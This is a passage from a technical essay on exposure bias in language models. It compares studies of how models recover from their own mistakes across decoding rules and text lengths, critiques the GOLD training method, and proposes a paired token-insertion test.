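The most direct evidence of recovery comes from a version of the experiment in which the model wrote a stretch of text after the shuffled passage, and He and colleagues scored only what followed that stretch. The longer the stretch, the less harm remained. This fits the experiment described earlier, in which random tokens raised the branching factor of newer models and the factor then generally fell again.

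Recovery here mostly means a return to fluent text. After a shuffled passage, a model can score well by writing a good Wikipedia sentence on another subject. In Troshin et al.'s example, the solution was fluent after the wrong price but never reached the right total. He et al. point out that a model that ignores all preceding text would pass their test, because no earlier mistake could affect it.

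### Whether the damage accumulates over longer texts

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) study longer outputs and reach a different conclusion. They treat text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. They had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens up to a length of 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert.

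Let ε be the model's average divergence from the expert per step on real text. Over T steps, the divergence would total Tε if the model's earlier choices did no harm. In the worst case, where each error makes later ones more likely, the total could in theory reach T²ε. Arora and colleagues measured the total on the model's own text and reported the percentage by which it exceeded Tε.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
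|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 69.7% | 81% |
| Greedy decoding | 61.0% | 90% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 22% |
| Pure sampling | 39.4% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% | 17% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 16% |

Every decoding rule produces some excess error, so the model's own text makes it diverge further from the expert. But the highest error is only 1.7 times the baseline, while the worst case for 512 tokens would be 512 times.

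The decoding rules also rank in the opposite order from what a test on translation or arithmetic would suggest. Greedy decoding accumulates more excess error than top-k sampling, and the most random rule accumulates the least. In the repetitive loops described earlier, the model is confident and the expert presumably disagrees. Randomness breaks these loops, so in open-ended writing it can itself help the model recover. But low excess error doesn't prove that the text is good. The other measures cover only repetition and range of vocabulary, and both tend to improve as text becomes more random.

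Both papers measure how much the next-token error grows when the model continues its own text under pure sampling. He et al. found an increase of 1% to 3%, and Arora et al. found 39%. Length is probably one reason for the difference, since the first experiment used passages of at most about 100 tokens. Another may be that the expert in the second experiment was fine-tuned to predict Wikipedia text, so the gap may grow whenever ordinary GPT-2 drifts into another style, even if the writing remains sensible.

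Results from Roush and colleagues suggest that damage can accumulate over even longer texts. They had six recent models write 16,000 tokens of fiction and graded passages of about 1,500 tokens. With k = 50, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the first passage's score from 7.0 to 6.7 and the last passage's score from 4.1 to 2.7. If the models recovered fully from each bad draw, the extra noise should lower early and late scores by about the same amount. The late scores fell more, even though half of the texts at temperature 1 ended in loops, compared with a tenth at 1.5. With only 48 texts per setting, the size of the difference is uncertain.

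### GOLD's ratings by length

Pang and He argue that GOLD reduces exposure bias. They collected 736 generated questions of different lengths from their maximum likelihood and GOLD-s models, and crowdworkers rated each from 1 to 4. Ratings of the maximum likelihood model's questions dropped beyond about 14 words, while ratings of GOLD's questions stayed fairly level. On human-written questions, the maximum likelihood model's average loss per token did not rise with position. Pang and He conclude that later words are not inherently harder to predict, and that the model does worse on them because of its own earlier mistakes.

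Different rates of bad words could produce the same ratings without any difference in recovery. Suppose neither model can recover from a bad word, so a question is good only if every word is acceptable. Suppose also that the chance of a bad word stays constant at 3% per word for one model and 0.5% for the other. The first model's share of good questions falls from 74% at 10 words to 54% at 20, while the second's falls only from 95% to 90%.

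The models also determined the length of each question; the researchers did not assign it. A question may be long because the model had already made an error, in which case comparing long questions with short ones partly compares failures with successes. One published question from the maximum likelihood model contains the phrase "the name of the project that was not digitize to digitize", while GOLD's question about the same passage is clear.

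GOLD's training procedure further weakens the explanation. GOLD learns only from reference texts, so its gradient always uses human-written prefixes, although Pang and He write that it trains on the histories that the model itself would produce. Even the exact importance weights, which Pang and He simplified, could not have introduced prefixes containing the model's own mistakes, because the data contained none. GOLD may still improve recovery as a side effect, but it does not directly train the model to recover from its own mistakes.

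### Forcing the same mistake on two models

Applied to two models at once, Troshin and colleagues' method could show whether GOLD or any other training procedure improves recovery. The steps would be:

1. Give both models the same prompt and the same partial output, let each continue greedily, and score the results.
2. Add the same token to both partial outputs. It should have a low rank under both models, for example between 6 and 20, the range that opens up when k rises from 5 to 20.
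3. Let both models continue greedily again, and record how much each score falls.
4. Repeat this for many prompts, positions and tokens, and compare the average falls.

Both models then start from the same mistake, however unlikely either was to make it, and greedy continuation adds no further random errors. Lowering the temperature could not produce the same result, because temperature never changes a greedy continuation.

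If GOLD's score fell as much as the maximum likelihood model's, its flatter curve would have to come from making fewer bad draws. A smaller fall would be evidence that GOLD tolerates noise better. A larger fall would mean GOLD has a weakness that its flat curve doesn't show, because the weakness appears only when something other than its own sampling, such as a user's edit, puts an unexpected word into the text.

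The tester could also multiply each model's loss after a bad token by its probability of drawing one. Suppose the maximum likelihood model draws a bad token in 10% of outputs and then loses 40 points, while GOLD draws one in 1% and then loses 30. Their expected losses are 4 points and 0.3 points. If the maximum likelihood model recovered as well as GOLD but still drew bad tokens in 10% of outputs, its expected loss would be 3 points, so better recovery alone would remove only 1 point of the 3.7-point gap.

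Some inserted tokens will be harmless synonyms, so human raters or a strong model should first check which ones are mistakes. The test suits translation, summarisation and arithmetic better than stories, where greedy continuation may end in a loop whatever token is inserted. A single insertion also can't show how a series of mistakes affects a model's output. Testing that would require inserting several tokens at set intervals, using the same tokens and positions for both models.
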